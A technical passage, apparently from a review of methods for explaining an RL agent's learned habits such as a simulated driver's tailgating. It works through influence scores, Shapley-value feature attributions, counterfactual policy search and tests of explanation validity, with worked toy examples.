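|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues trained both robots with Adam, while their derivation, like TracIn's, assumes SGD.

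The sampling effect made almost no difference on these two tasks, but it mattered on FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues trained with SGD and tested the removal of single records. The correlation there was 0.69 with both effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the difference between them is too small to tell which method is better. FrozenLake had a much higher learning rate and a less sharply curved loss than the robot tasks, which may explain why sampling mattered more. Liu and colleagues say it is still unclear when the sampling effect dominates.

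They also used the scores to filter data, in a procedure called RINSE. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, discards some of the most harmful, and repeats the training from the same starting point with the rest. Across six tasks, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to match its performance. In the same comparison, Hu and colleagues' filter needed about 32% fewer on average. Scoring and retraining make each round take 62% to 128% longer, so RINSE reduces total training time less consistently. It took about a third less time than PPO on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, but slightly longer on Ant.

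All these experiments used the return as the target, so nobody has yet tested RL-IF on a separate behaviour measure. Substituting such a measure, m, would be simple, because the target enters the calculation only through its gradient at the final policy, which ∇m could replace. The score would then estimate how much lower or higher m would be at the end of training without the record, which comes much closer to answering "why is m(π) high?" than a single-round score does.

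The time span is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of longer windows levelled off at around five rounds, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their highway driver for 100 rounds. One could divide a long run into short windows and score each separately, but that would again miss any effect of a record in one window on the data collected in the next.

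## Finding which observed features a behaviour depends on

Training records can help show how a habit arose, but designers may also want to know what triggers it. A driver that speeds up behind other cars might be responding to its own speed, to a gap in the next lane, or to nothing in particular. Rachum and colleagues propose to find out by dividing a measure of the behaviour among the features the agent observes. They start from SVERL-P, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) developed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* to divide an agent's return in this way.

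### Dividing credit among players

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can.

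If the parties join a vote one at a time in a random order, the first cannot pass it alone, the second always makes it pass, and the third changes nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though party A has 49 seats and party C has only 2.

In general, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

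Here F is the set of all n players, C is a group that does not include i, and v(C) is the result C achieves alone. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in C join before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
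- **Nullity:** a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the credit equally among all players satisfies those three, but it would give a quarter of the credit to a fourth party with no seats.

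### Hiding features from a policy

To apply this to an agent, let the players be the observed features and let v(C) be what the agent achieves when it can see only the features in C. A policy network expects all of its inputs, so one cannot simply leave some out. In SVERL-P, the agent instead averages its action probabilities over all the situations that match what it can still see:

$$\pi_C(a\mid o)=\sum_{o'}p^\pi(o'\mid o_C)\,\pi(a\mid o')$$

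The visible part of the observation is o_C, and p^π(o′|o_C) is the probability that an agent following its usual policy is in situation o′ when it sees o_C. Beechey and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state, so "observation" and "state" mean the same thing here. If a driver can see only that a car is close, π_C averages the driver's action probabilities over all the situations in which a car is close, weighted by how often the driver meets each one.

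SVERL-P uses the expected return as v(C), and it has two versions. The **local** version hides features only in the observation o that one wants to explain:

$$v^{\text{local}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[G_0\mid o_0=o],\qquad \hat\pi=\begin{cases}\pi_C & \text{at } o\\ \pi & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

The **global** version hides them everywhere:

$$v^{\text{global}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}[G_0\mid o_0=o]$$

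It then averages the resulting Shapley values over all observations, weighted by how often the agent meets each one.

The 2025 framework illustrates what the local version measures with a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. The second points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, the road to the left is just as short, but at the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

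If the car can see either the direction or the distance, it can tell which junction it is at. If it can see neither, it turns left or right with equal probability.

| | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the car sees the whole sign | 8 | 9 |
| Return if it sees neither feature | 8 | 4 |
| Each feature's contribution to return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Each feature's contribution to the probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |

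The sign determines the car's choice at both junctions but affects its return only at the second. SVERL-P would therefore give the sign no credit for the first turn.

Beechey and colleagues tested SVERL-P on small games and grid worlds. In one grid world, the global contributions were 1.43 for the agent's x-coordinate and 0.64 for its y-coordinate. Some local contributions were negative because partial information can mislead the agent. In a taxi game, for example, seeing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the expected return. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to head for the destination too early.

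### Replacing the return with a behaviour measure

To explain a habit, Rachum and colleagues would replace the expected return with the measure m, so that v(C) = m(π_C). In their example, which uses invented numbers, the distance to the car ahead contributes +0.23 to m(π) and relative speed contributes −0.11.

A simple made-up driver illustrates the calculation. It observes only whether the car ahead is close or far and whether the gap is closing, and it meets all four combinations equally often. Each combination's score is 1 − π(SLOWER), as in the tailgating measure.

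| Situation | π(SLOWER) | Score | Contribution of distance | Contribution of closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, closing | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.275 | −0.175 |
| Close, not closing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 | +0.175 |
| Far, closing | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.275 | −0.125 |
| Far, not closing | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.225 | +0.125 |

In the first row, the car is close and the gap is closing. A driver that sees neither feature scores 0.55, the average of all four scores. If it sees only that the car is close, it scores 0.3, the average of the first two. If it sees only that the gap is closing, it scores 0.4. With both features it scores 0.1. Learning the distance first changes the score by 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25, and learning it second changes it by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, for an average of −0.275. The same steps give −0.175 for closing speed, and the two contributions add up to 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45.

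The tailgating measure covers only the close situations, so m is 0.3. By linearity, each feature's contribution to m is its average contribution over the first two rows, which is −0.25 for distance and 0 for closing speed. Seeing the distance therefore makes this driver tailgate less.

The same property makes contrastive measures easy to handle, but it can also let a feature shared by the fact and the foil appear in the explanation, which does not fit Lipton's Difference Condition. For example, the driver's probability of not slowing behind a close car is 0.4 higher when the gap isn't closing than when it is. Subtracting the first row from the second attributes 0.35 of this difference to closing speed and 0.05 to distance, even though the distance is the same in both situations. Distance gets some credit because closing speed affects the driver more when the car ahead is close. *Explaining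 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Shapley values for a different contrast, the gap in expected return between the best action and an alternative.

### How much of this already existed

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues gave a formula for calculating Shapley values for action probabilities. They called the results valuable but moved on to explaining return, because action probabilities do not show how well an agent performs. Their 2025 framework explains an agent's behaviour, meaning its choice of action in a given state, in its own right, alongside the outcomes of its actions and predictions of those outcomes.

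They also suggest averaging the contributions over a chosen set 𝒟 of states and actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a)\big]$$

Here π̃ is the action probability with some features hidden. If 𝒟 contains only situations with a car close ahead, and the action is always SLOWER, this average is the negative of the feature's contribution to the tailgating measure. For measures that are averages of action probabilities, the 2025 framework therefore already contains the calculation that Rachum and colleagues propose. Rachum and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but not this framework. They add the idea of choosing 𝒟 to represent a habit that somebody wants explained, which Beechey and colleagues had mostly left for future work.

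It also covers measures that are not simple averages. Suppose a trader buys one share when a signal is positive and sells one when it is negative, and the two signals are equally common. The risk-appetite measure averages the size of the trade, so it equals 1. If the trader cannot see the signal, its average action is zero and the measure falls to zero, so the signal's contribution is 1. Averaging the signal's contributions to the action itself would give zero, because buying and selling cancel out.

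### What a contribution of zero can mean

In the driving example, seeing the closing speed lowers the driver's tailgating score by 0.175 when the gap is closing and raises it by 0.175 when it is not. These effects average to zero, so someone who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the driver would behave the same without a speed sensor.

One remedy is to average the absolute values, as Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do in *ReShap* for agents that play Atari games. In the close situations, the averages would be 0.25 for distance and 0.175 for closing speed. But absolute values don't show whether a feature strengthens or weakens the habit, and they no longer add up to the change in m. For an industrial compressed-air system, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) also plots each feature's contribution against its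 value. Such a plot would show the two opposite effects of closing speed.

Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to an action probability always average to zero when 𝒟 covers everything the agent encounters. This happens because hiding a feature replaces each probability with an average over matching situations, which leaves the overall average unchanged. In the table above, both columns of contributions add up to zero. A tailgating measure avoids this because it covers only some situations, but a measure of how often the driver chooses FASTER across all its driving would not.

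Contributions of zero are sometimes correct. A driver that chooses IDLE whatever it sees has the highest possible tailgating score, but no feature contributes to it. Qian and colleagues found a similar case in Ms. Pac-Man, where one of their trained agents took the same action throughout and the contributions of all 16 features were negligible. Shapley values can show that such a habit doesn't depend on the observation, but the explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's training.

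### Filling in what the agent cannot see

The axioms guarantee a unique division only after someone has decided what the agent would do without a feature. SVERL-P uses the *conditional* approach, which fills in hidden features with values that occur together with the visible ones. The *marginal* approach ignores that relationship and takes the hidden values from any situation the agent meets. SHAP, a popular Python package for calculating Shapley values, uses the marginal approach in most earlier applications to reinforcement learning.

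The two approaches can give different answers about which features matter. Suppose the car at the junctions has a network that uses only the direction on the sign. The conditional approach still gives direction and distance 0.25 each, because either one identifies the junction. The marginal approach gives direction 0.5 and distance 0, which describes the network better. But it has to run the network on a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, and no such sign exists. In the highway example, it could run the network on an observation with two cars in the same place.

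Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. But this approach could give half the credit to a distance sensor that the network never uses, which can mislead designers who want to know whether removing the sensor would change the car's choices.

Contributions also depend on the traffic. Suppose the four-situation driver keeps the same policy but moves to a road where distance and closing speed are related. Close cars with a closing gap and far cars without one now make up 40% of situations each, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Here are the contributions when a car is close and the gap is closing:

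| Road and approach | Distance | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original road, either approach | −0.275 | −0.175 |
| New road, conditional | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| New road, marginal | −0.26 | −0.16 |

The driver's score in this situation is 0.1 throughout. A fixed-observation measure doesn't depend on the traffic, but its explanation does.

This also weakens one advantage of fixed-observation measures. Unlike SVERL-P, the adapted method doesn't have to run every modified policy, but it still needs data on which situations arise under the original policy. If 𝒟 contains a situation that the agent never encounters, there may be no matching situations to average over.

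### Too many features, and the wrong ones

An exact calculation requires v(C) for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. The highway observation contains 25 numbers, so it has about 34 million subsets. With a rollout-based measure, each subset would also need its own set of episodes. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 features, and note that the original SVERL-P experiments used only small tasks with exact solutions and did not include neural-network policies. The largest of these tasks was a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states.

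Beechey and colleagues suggest treating groups of features as single players. Grouping the highway matrix by vehicle leaves five players and only 32 subsets, but then one can't separate the effect of a car's distance from that of its speed.

Another problem is that none of the matrix's 25 entries is "the distance to the car ahead". In the six observations used for the collision measure, the nearest car ahead in the driver's lane is the third of the other vehicles in four cases and the second in one. In the remaining case, no listed car is in that lane. Averaging the contributions of a fixed row would therefore mix cars in different positions. Getting a result like the hypothetical +0.23 would first require rearranging the observation so that each feature always has the same meaning.

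### A faster approximation

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate each feature's contribution. The first network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from observations with random features masked. It cannot recover the exact probabilities from partial information, so it minimises squared error by predicting their average over all situations that match the visible features, which is π_C.

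A second network predicts the contributions of all features at once. Training pushes the contributions of each random subset C to add up to v(C) − v(∅), and a final correction divides any remaining error in the total equally among the features. In the first row of the driving example, distance alone changes the score by −0.25 and closing speed alone by −0.15. These sum to −0.40, but the total change is −0.45. Splitting the missing −0.05 equally gives −0.275 and −0.175, the exact Shapley values.

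Beechey and Şimşek mainly tested this on agents that play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1 in an action probability. That is nearly as large as the −0.11 in Rachum and colleagues' imaginary result. The errors also accumulate, because the second network learns from the first one's estimates.

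Training took more updates as the number of states grew, but extra features made little difference if the number of states stayed the same. In Mastermind versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, training converged reliably after about two million updates across the two networks. Nobody can calculate the exact answers for games of this size, so these runs show that the method is computationally feasible but not that it is accurate. One explanation did look sensible, in that the agent's latest guesses had the most influence on its next one, while a redundant first guess and the unused rows of the board had almost none.

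A simpler variant drops the first network and uses one randomly chosen matching situation each time. In the small game, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of π_C.

FastSVERL can also keep its estimates up to date while the agent is learning. When Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks only once or twice per policy update, the error rose sharply as the agent improved. With 10 or 50 updates, it stayed fairly low. On the highway, updating the estimates during training could show whether the driver came to rely on different features as it began to speed up. However, highway positions and speeds are continuous, so states rarely match exactly. Beechey and Şimşek identify continuous states as a key challenge, and they have not tested whether the explanations help people.

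### What the agent relies on and why it learned to

Even exact Shapley values don't explain how training led to a high m(π), because they depend only on the policy, the measure and the situations the agent meets. Two drivers with the same policy on the same road therefore get identical Shapley values, even if one learned to ignore closing speed because of bad advantage estimates and the other because the speed reward outweighed the crash penalty. Influence scores are meant to distinguish between such causes.

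Beechey and colleagues also warn that the contributions do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, and that people tend to read too much into them. For example, in the 2023 paper they themselves gave a plausible explanation for why the taxi's y-coordinate mattered much more than its x-coordinate in one situation, but later discovered that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

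In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines contributed negatively to the agent's return, perhaps because seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. Each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square was positive, as expected if this explanation is right.

A similar follow-up for a habit could combine the two kinds of explanation, though nobody has tried this yet. If closing speed has opposite effects in different situations, one could define a contrastive measure that compares closing and non-closing gaps, then use influence scores to look for the training records that created the difference.

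## Finding the smallest policy change that alters a behaviour

The last of the three methods that Rachum and colleagues want to adapt compares the agent with a slightly different agent that shows less of the habit. It builds on **counterfactual explanations** of classifiers, which identify the smallest change to an input that would change the output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it had the applicant's income been $500 higher. COUNTERPOL, the method in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023), changes the policy instead of the input. It looks for a policy that achieves a chosen return while staying as close as possible to the original.

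### How COUNTERPOL searches

If π₀ is the original policy and J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, COUNTERPOL minimises

$$|J(\pi)-R_{\text{target}}|+k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the distance from the target return, and the second is the KL divergence from the original policy, weighted by k.

Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes (ten in most of the experiments) and average the returns to estimate J.
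2. Stop if the estimate is close enough to the target.
3. Otherwise, use the same episodes to calculate the ordinary policy gradient. Follow it if the return is too low, and go the opposite way if it is too high.
4. Average the KL divergence over the situations in those episodes, and correct the step to keep it small.

If the target is far away, the KL term can stop the policy from reaching it. COUNTERPOL therefore replaces π₀ in that term with the current policy after every ten updates, or every five in the hardest task. This lets the search cover any distance in small stages. But the penalty then limits only the distance from the latest reference policy, so the final policy may not be the closest one to the original.

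The moving reference also makes COUNTERPOL resemble a standard way of training agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) presents TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that maximises return at each update while limiting the average KL divergence from the previous policy. Suppose R_target is the highest return possible in the task. J can never exceed it, so |J − R_target| is R_target − J, and minimising COUNTERPOL's objective is the same as maximising

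$$J(\pi)-k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$$

where π_i is the current reference. This is TRPO's objective with the limit turned into a penalty. With the highest possible target, then, the search for an explanation is just more training.

Schulman and colleagues explain that TRPO uses a limit rather than a penalty because it is hard to find one penalty weight that works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem. COUNTERPOL has the same difficulty. Deshmukh and colleagues set k to 1 in two of their tasks, 10 in another two and 100,000 in the fifth.

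### Reaching a target return

They first tested COUNTERPOL on three simple control tasks, with three original policies and three target returns in each. The average final return was within the chosen threshold of the target in all 27 cases. In CartPole, where the agent earns a point for each timestep it keeps a pole balanced, up to 500, the threshold was 10 points. The table shows how many times the reference had to move, averaged over three runs:

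| Original return | Target 50 | Target 250 | Target 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 278 | 10 | 303 |
| 368.2 | 108 | 1,340 | 69 |
| 500.0 | 833 | 721 | 557 |

Deshmukh and colleagues observe that closer targets needed fewer moves. This is often true, but going from 368 to 250 took twelve times as many moves as going from 368 to 50. Reaching 250 required about 134,000 episodes, at ten updates per move and ten episodes per update. In Acrobot, the policy that started at −146.7 needed fewer moves to reach −80 than to reach −120.

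The search stops only when its estimate is near the target, so these results show that it finished, but not that it found the smallest change. The main results don't include the KL divergence between each new policy and the original. They also don't compare COUNTERPOL with the obvious alternative of picking an earlier or later policy from the same training run that has the target return.

LunarLander, one of the more complex tasks, gives a better idea of what such an explanation looks like. The original policy had an average return of 50. It started slowly, fell quickly after covering half the distance, and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target return of 0, it started fast, went into free fall and landed outside the flags.

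In BipedalWalker, the robot walked oddly, kneeling on its right leg and striding with its left. At a target return of 150 it walked faster and more upright, and at a target of 50 it knelt more and sometimes fell. This comes close to explaining the habit, because it suggests that kneeling lowers the return. But Deshmukh and colleagues found these differences by watching sample episodes, and more than one aspect of the gait changed at once.

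COUNTERPOL seems to have no published replication. Two reproducibility studies from 2024 tested *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, a different method by some of the same researchers, so their results are not evidence about COUNTERPOL.

### Aiming the search at a behaviour

Rachum and colleagues propose to replace the return with a behaviour measure m(π), and the target return with a target level m*:

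$$|m(\pi)-m^*|+k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

In a hypothetical example, lowering the collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 would require the driver to shift probability from FASTER to SLOWER when a car is close ahead, while acting almost as before elsewhere.

For example, suppose a driver has a car close ahead in two situations and chooses FASTER with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The measure m is the average, 0.7, and the target is 0.5. For simplicity, we treat the target as a hard requirement and look for the new probabilities, q₁ and q₂, that meet it with the smallest total KL divergence.

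If the original probability of FASTER in a situation is p, the KL divergence there is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

and its derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). At the minimum, this derivative must be the same in both situations. Otherwise one could save some divergence by lowering q a little more in one situation and a little less in the other. The stationarity condition is therefore

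$$\frac{q_1-0.9}{q_1(1-q_1)}=\frac{q_2-0.5}{q_2(1-q_2)}$$

For the average to be 0.5, q₁ and q₂ must add up to 1, which makes the two denominators equal. It follows that q₁ − 0.9 = q₂ − 0.5, so q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.3. Changing only one situation would cost much more:

| New probabilities of FASTER | KL in first situation | KL in second situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.203 |
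| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Both probabilities fall by the same amount here, 0.2, only because of the target chosen. With a target of 0.6, they become about 0.82 and 0.38, so the first falls by only 0.08 and the second by 0.12. Shifting the probability of a choice the driver is undecided about counts as a smaller policy change than an equal shift in a choice it makes almost every time. The largest changes in a counterfactual policy may therefore be in situations where the habit is fairly weak.

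With a penalty instead of a hard requirement, the result depends on k. If the KL term is the average over the two situations, any k below about 1.05 gives an average probability of exactly 0.5. With k = 2, the search stops at 0.61, and with k = 10 it stops at 0.68, which barely changes the driver. Moving the reference during the search would bring the average to 0.5 but lead to a different policy. For example, if the driver first goes to 0.6 and the reference then moves there, the closest policy with an average of 0.5 has probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. With many tiny stages, the probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25.

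### Which observations should the KL term cover?

Rachum and colleagues say that "no rollouts are needed" in their version. For m itself, this holds only if it is a fixed-observation measure.

The KL term needs observations too, and COUNTERPOL gets them from rollouts. The cheapest substitute is to reuse the observations in the measure, but that leaves the policy free to change everywhere else. The toy driver used earlier to illustrate influence scores shows what can go wrong. It has two weights, the first of which affects its probability of FASTER on any road and the second only when a car is close ahead. Both start at zero, so it chooses FASTER half the time in either situation. Suppose m is the probability of FASTER with a car close ahead, the target is 0.2, and the KL term covers only that situation. All the drivers below meet the target and have exactly the same KL divergence:

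| Weights | FASTER, car close ahead | FASTER, clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1.39 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| −0.69 and −0.69 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 and −4.39 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it would find the second driver. Someone who compared this driver with the original might wrongly conclude that tailgating less requires driving more slowly on a clear road. Adding the clear road to the KL term makes the first driver the only answer.

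Real networks have the same problem. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study **churn**, the change in a network's outputs for situations outside the current training batch. They point out that PPO can stay within its clipping limits on that batch and still exceed them in other situations. They therefore sample a second batch and penalise changes to the policy there. This reduced churn and usually improved PPO's return on simulated robot tasks.

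There is also some evidence that a narrow KL term gives wider protection. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The KL divergence on the digits alone predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96. In language models, the same relationship had an R² of 0.71. So a policy that changes little where one measures it may also change little elsewhere. But this is a tendency across many trained models, and the study measured lost accuracy, which may not reveal a new habit. The three toy drivers have identical KL divergences but behave very differently on a clear road.

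A sensible choice for the highway would be a large sample of observations from the original driver's episodes. The designers could collect it once, or use stored training data, and then run the whole search by backpropagation. However, the new driver may get into situations that the original never met. COUNTERPOL's own approach covers the situations that the new policy meets, but not those that only the original met. Using both kinds of observation would cover most of the situations that either one misses, but it would require some new rollouts.

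The mix of observations also affects how large a policy change appears. The theory behind TRPO limits the KL divergence in every state, but *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits the average instead because so many separate limits would be impractical. It reports similar performance in training. In an explanation, however, an average can hide a drastic change in a rare situation. If a car is close ahead in 1% of the observations, a divergence of 0.5 in each of those observations adds only 0.005 to the average.

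### What a nearby policy explains

A counterfactual policy shows where the driver would have to act differently, but it doesn't explain how the driver came to act as it does. As with Shapley values, two drivers with the same policy would get the same explanation even if they had learned that policy for different reasons.

With a fixed-observation measure, the answer can also be close to trivial. If the policy could change freely in each situation, the smallest change would alter its choices only in the situations the measure covers, which is predictable from the formula. The imagined result for the collision measure is mostly trivial in this way. The search can still show how the change is divided among those situations, and what else has to change because the network uses the same weights in every situation.

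A rollout-based measure can give more surprising answers, because earlier choices affect how often the habit occurs. On the two-state road from the discussion of reweighting, the driver could reduce the habit by pressing FASTER less often when close to another car, or by avoiding getting close. If the KL term weights each state by the share of time the original driver spends there, the smallest policy change that slightly reduces the habit does both. It lowers the probability of FASTER four times as much when the driver is close as when it is far away.

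The new policy's return is also informative, although measuring it requires rollouts. The adapted objective does nothing to keep the return high, so a driver that tailgates less might also earn much less, or crash in new ways. If the return falls, one possible reason is that the reward favours tailgating. If it rises, the original driver could have done better, which suggests a failure of training. Neither conclusion is certain, because the search is for a driver similar to the original, not for the best driver with that level of tailgating.

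To keep the loss small, one could require the new policy to retain, say, 95% of the original return. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a related training procedure that first improves the policy's reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies a constraint. If the constraint were m(π) ≤ m*, this would train a driver to maximise reward without exceeding the chosen level of tailgating. But repeated reward improvements could move the policy far from the original, which would make it less useful as an explanation.

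### More than one smallest change

Rachum and colleagues warn that the search may find any of several equally small changes, depending on where it starts. The answer also depends on what "small" means. These are the solutions to the two-situation example under different definitions:

| Quantity to minimise | New probabilities of FASTER |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| KL(new‖original) | 0.75 and 0.25 |
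| Largest change in either situation | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Number of situations changed | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Average change | Any split of the total reduction of 0.4 |

No single definition of the smallest change suits every purpose. Changing the agent's action in only a few situations makes an explanation easier to read, while a small KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps the overall pattern of choices similar.

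In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) combine the last three definitions in the table. They look for the smallest change to a strategy that brings the probability of an unwanted outcome below a limit. That probability is a rollout-based measure, but they can calculate it without running any episodes because they work with a known model of the task.

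In the main example, an impatient loan applicant has a 41.1% chance of ending up without a loan, which is above the 20% limit. The solution changes only one decision, so that when the bank asks for a revised application, the applicant gives up with probability 0.14 instead of 0.7. The program presents such results as text, listing the states in which to raise or lower the probability of each action.

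Kobialka and colleagues also searched for several different solutions to the same problem. The later solutions made new changes but were only slightly further from the original strategy than the first. A single counterfactual policy can therefore give the false impression that there is only one way to reduce a habit.

The method found solutions within minutes for some models with thousands of states, but it ran out of time on the hardest cases in the larger models. It cannot handle the highway, where positions and speeds are continuous. One could still apply the idea to COUNTERPOL by running the search from several starting points and reporting the changes that appear every time.

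### Using a contrast as the target

A contrastive measure can replace m in the same objective, and it affects where the removed probability goes. Suppose that, with a car close ahead, the driver chooses FASTER with probability 0.6 and each of the other four actions with probability 0.1. If the target concerns only FASTER, the smallest change in KL divergence divides the removed probability among the other actions in proportion to their original probabilities. The driver would become more likely to slow down, but just as much more likely to swerve left. If the target is instead an action contrast of zero between FASTER and SLOWER, all of it goes to SLOWER:

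| Action | Original | FASTER lowered to 0.35 | Contrast lowered to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SLOWER | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Each of the other three | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The second search finds what would have to change for the driver to slow down as often as it speeds up. The imagined shift from FASTER to SLOWER in the collision example fits this kind of target better than it fits the collision measure, which doesn't include SLOWER.

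The closest policy that removes an observation contrast may change behaviour in both situations. Suppose the driver chooses FASTER with probability 0.9 when a car is close ahead and 0.5 on a clear road, and the target is to remove the difference of 0.4. The closest policy chooses FASTER with probability 0.7 in both situations, so half of the difference disappears because the driver chooses FASTER more often on the clear road. Finding the change needed behind other cars alone requires fixing the clear-road probability at 0.5. The probability behind another car then has to fall to 0.5, and the total KL divergence rises from 0.203 to 0.368.

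## Testing whether the explanations are correct and useful

An explanation of the driver's tailgating can be false, for example if it attributes the tailgating to training records that had no effect on it. It can also be true but not help the designers who have to fix the driver. Researchers need experiments on the agent to find out whether an explanation is true, and experiments on people to find out whether it is useful.

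### A lesson from saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain how agents play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims based on saliency maps, drawn from a pool of 90 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had any further experimental support. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

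Atrey and colleagues therefore suggest writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute. It should name the objects that are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. They tested three such claims by changing the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which they could set the position of every object:

| Claim | Change to the game | Result |
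|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims at tunnels in the wall of bricks | Shift the bricks sideways, including the tunnel | Highlighting of the tunnel weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other |
| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Play got worse by varying amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed |
| In Amidar, the agent notices enemies that are close | Move the enemies closer or further away | Highlighting did not depend on distance |

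The Breakout result shows that the highlighting was poor evidence that the agent was aiming at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured the highlighting, not where the ball went, so the agent may still have been aiming at them. In the score experiment, the map correctly highlighted the score as something that affected the agent, but it didn't show which changes to the score would do harm. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

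They also point out that saliency methods cannot define a concept like "aiming". A behaviour measure could help. One could measure how often the agent sends the ball towards the tunnel before and after moving the tunnel.

### An experiment for each adapted method

Each of the three adaptations that Rachum and colleagues propose would need its own experiment.

The test for influence scores is to remove the records with the highest scores, repeat the training and measure the behaviour again. For the toy driver with two training records, one training step on both records with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the average probability of FASTER from 0.5 to 0.525. The record with a score of 0.375 supposedly caused the rise, and repeating the step without it lowers the probability to 0.4875, as expected.

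Testing a real driver takes more care, because removing any records changes the policy somewhat. The experimenters should therefore compare the retrained driver with one that lost the same number of randomly chosen records. They should remove records in groups, since removing one record may have little effect if similar ones remain, and repeat the training several times to average out chance. They can measure m at the end of the same round, which tests the score as defined, or after training finishes, which tests the effect the designers want to know about. The results may still be unclear, since even RL-IF's scores for the return had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the effects of retraining on two robot tasks.

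One can test Shapley values by hiding a feature and measuring m again, but this is a real test only if the values come from an approximation such as FastSVERL. Exact values are already calculated by hiding features, so for them it only checks the arithmetic. For example, the driver with four possible situations had a tailgating score of 0.3, to which distance contributed −0.25. Hiding the distance should make the driver tailgate more, and the score does rise, to 0.55.

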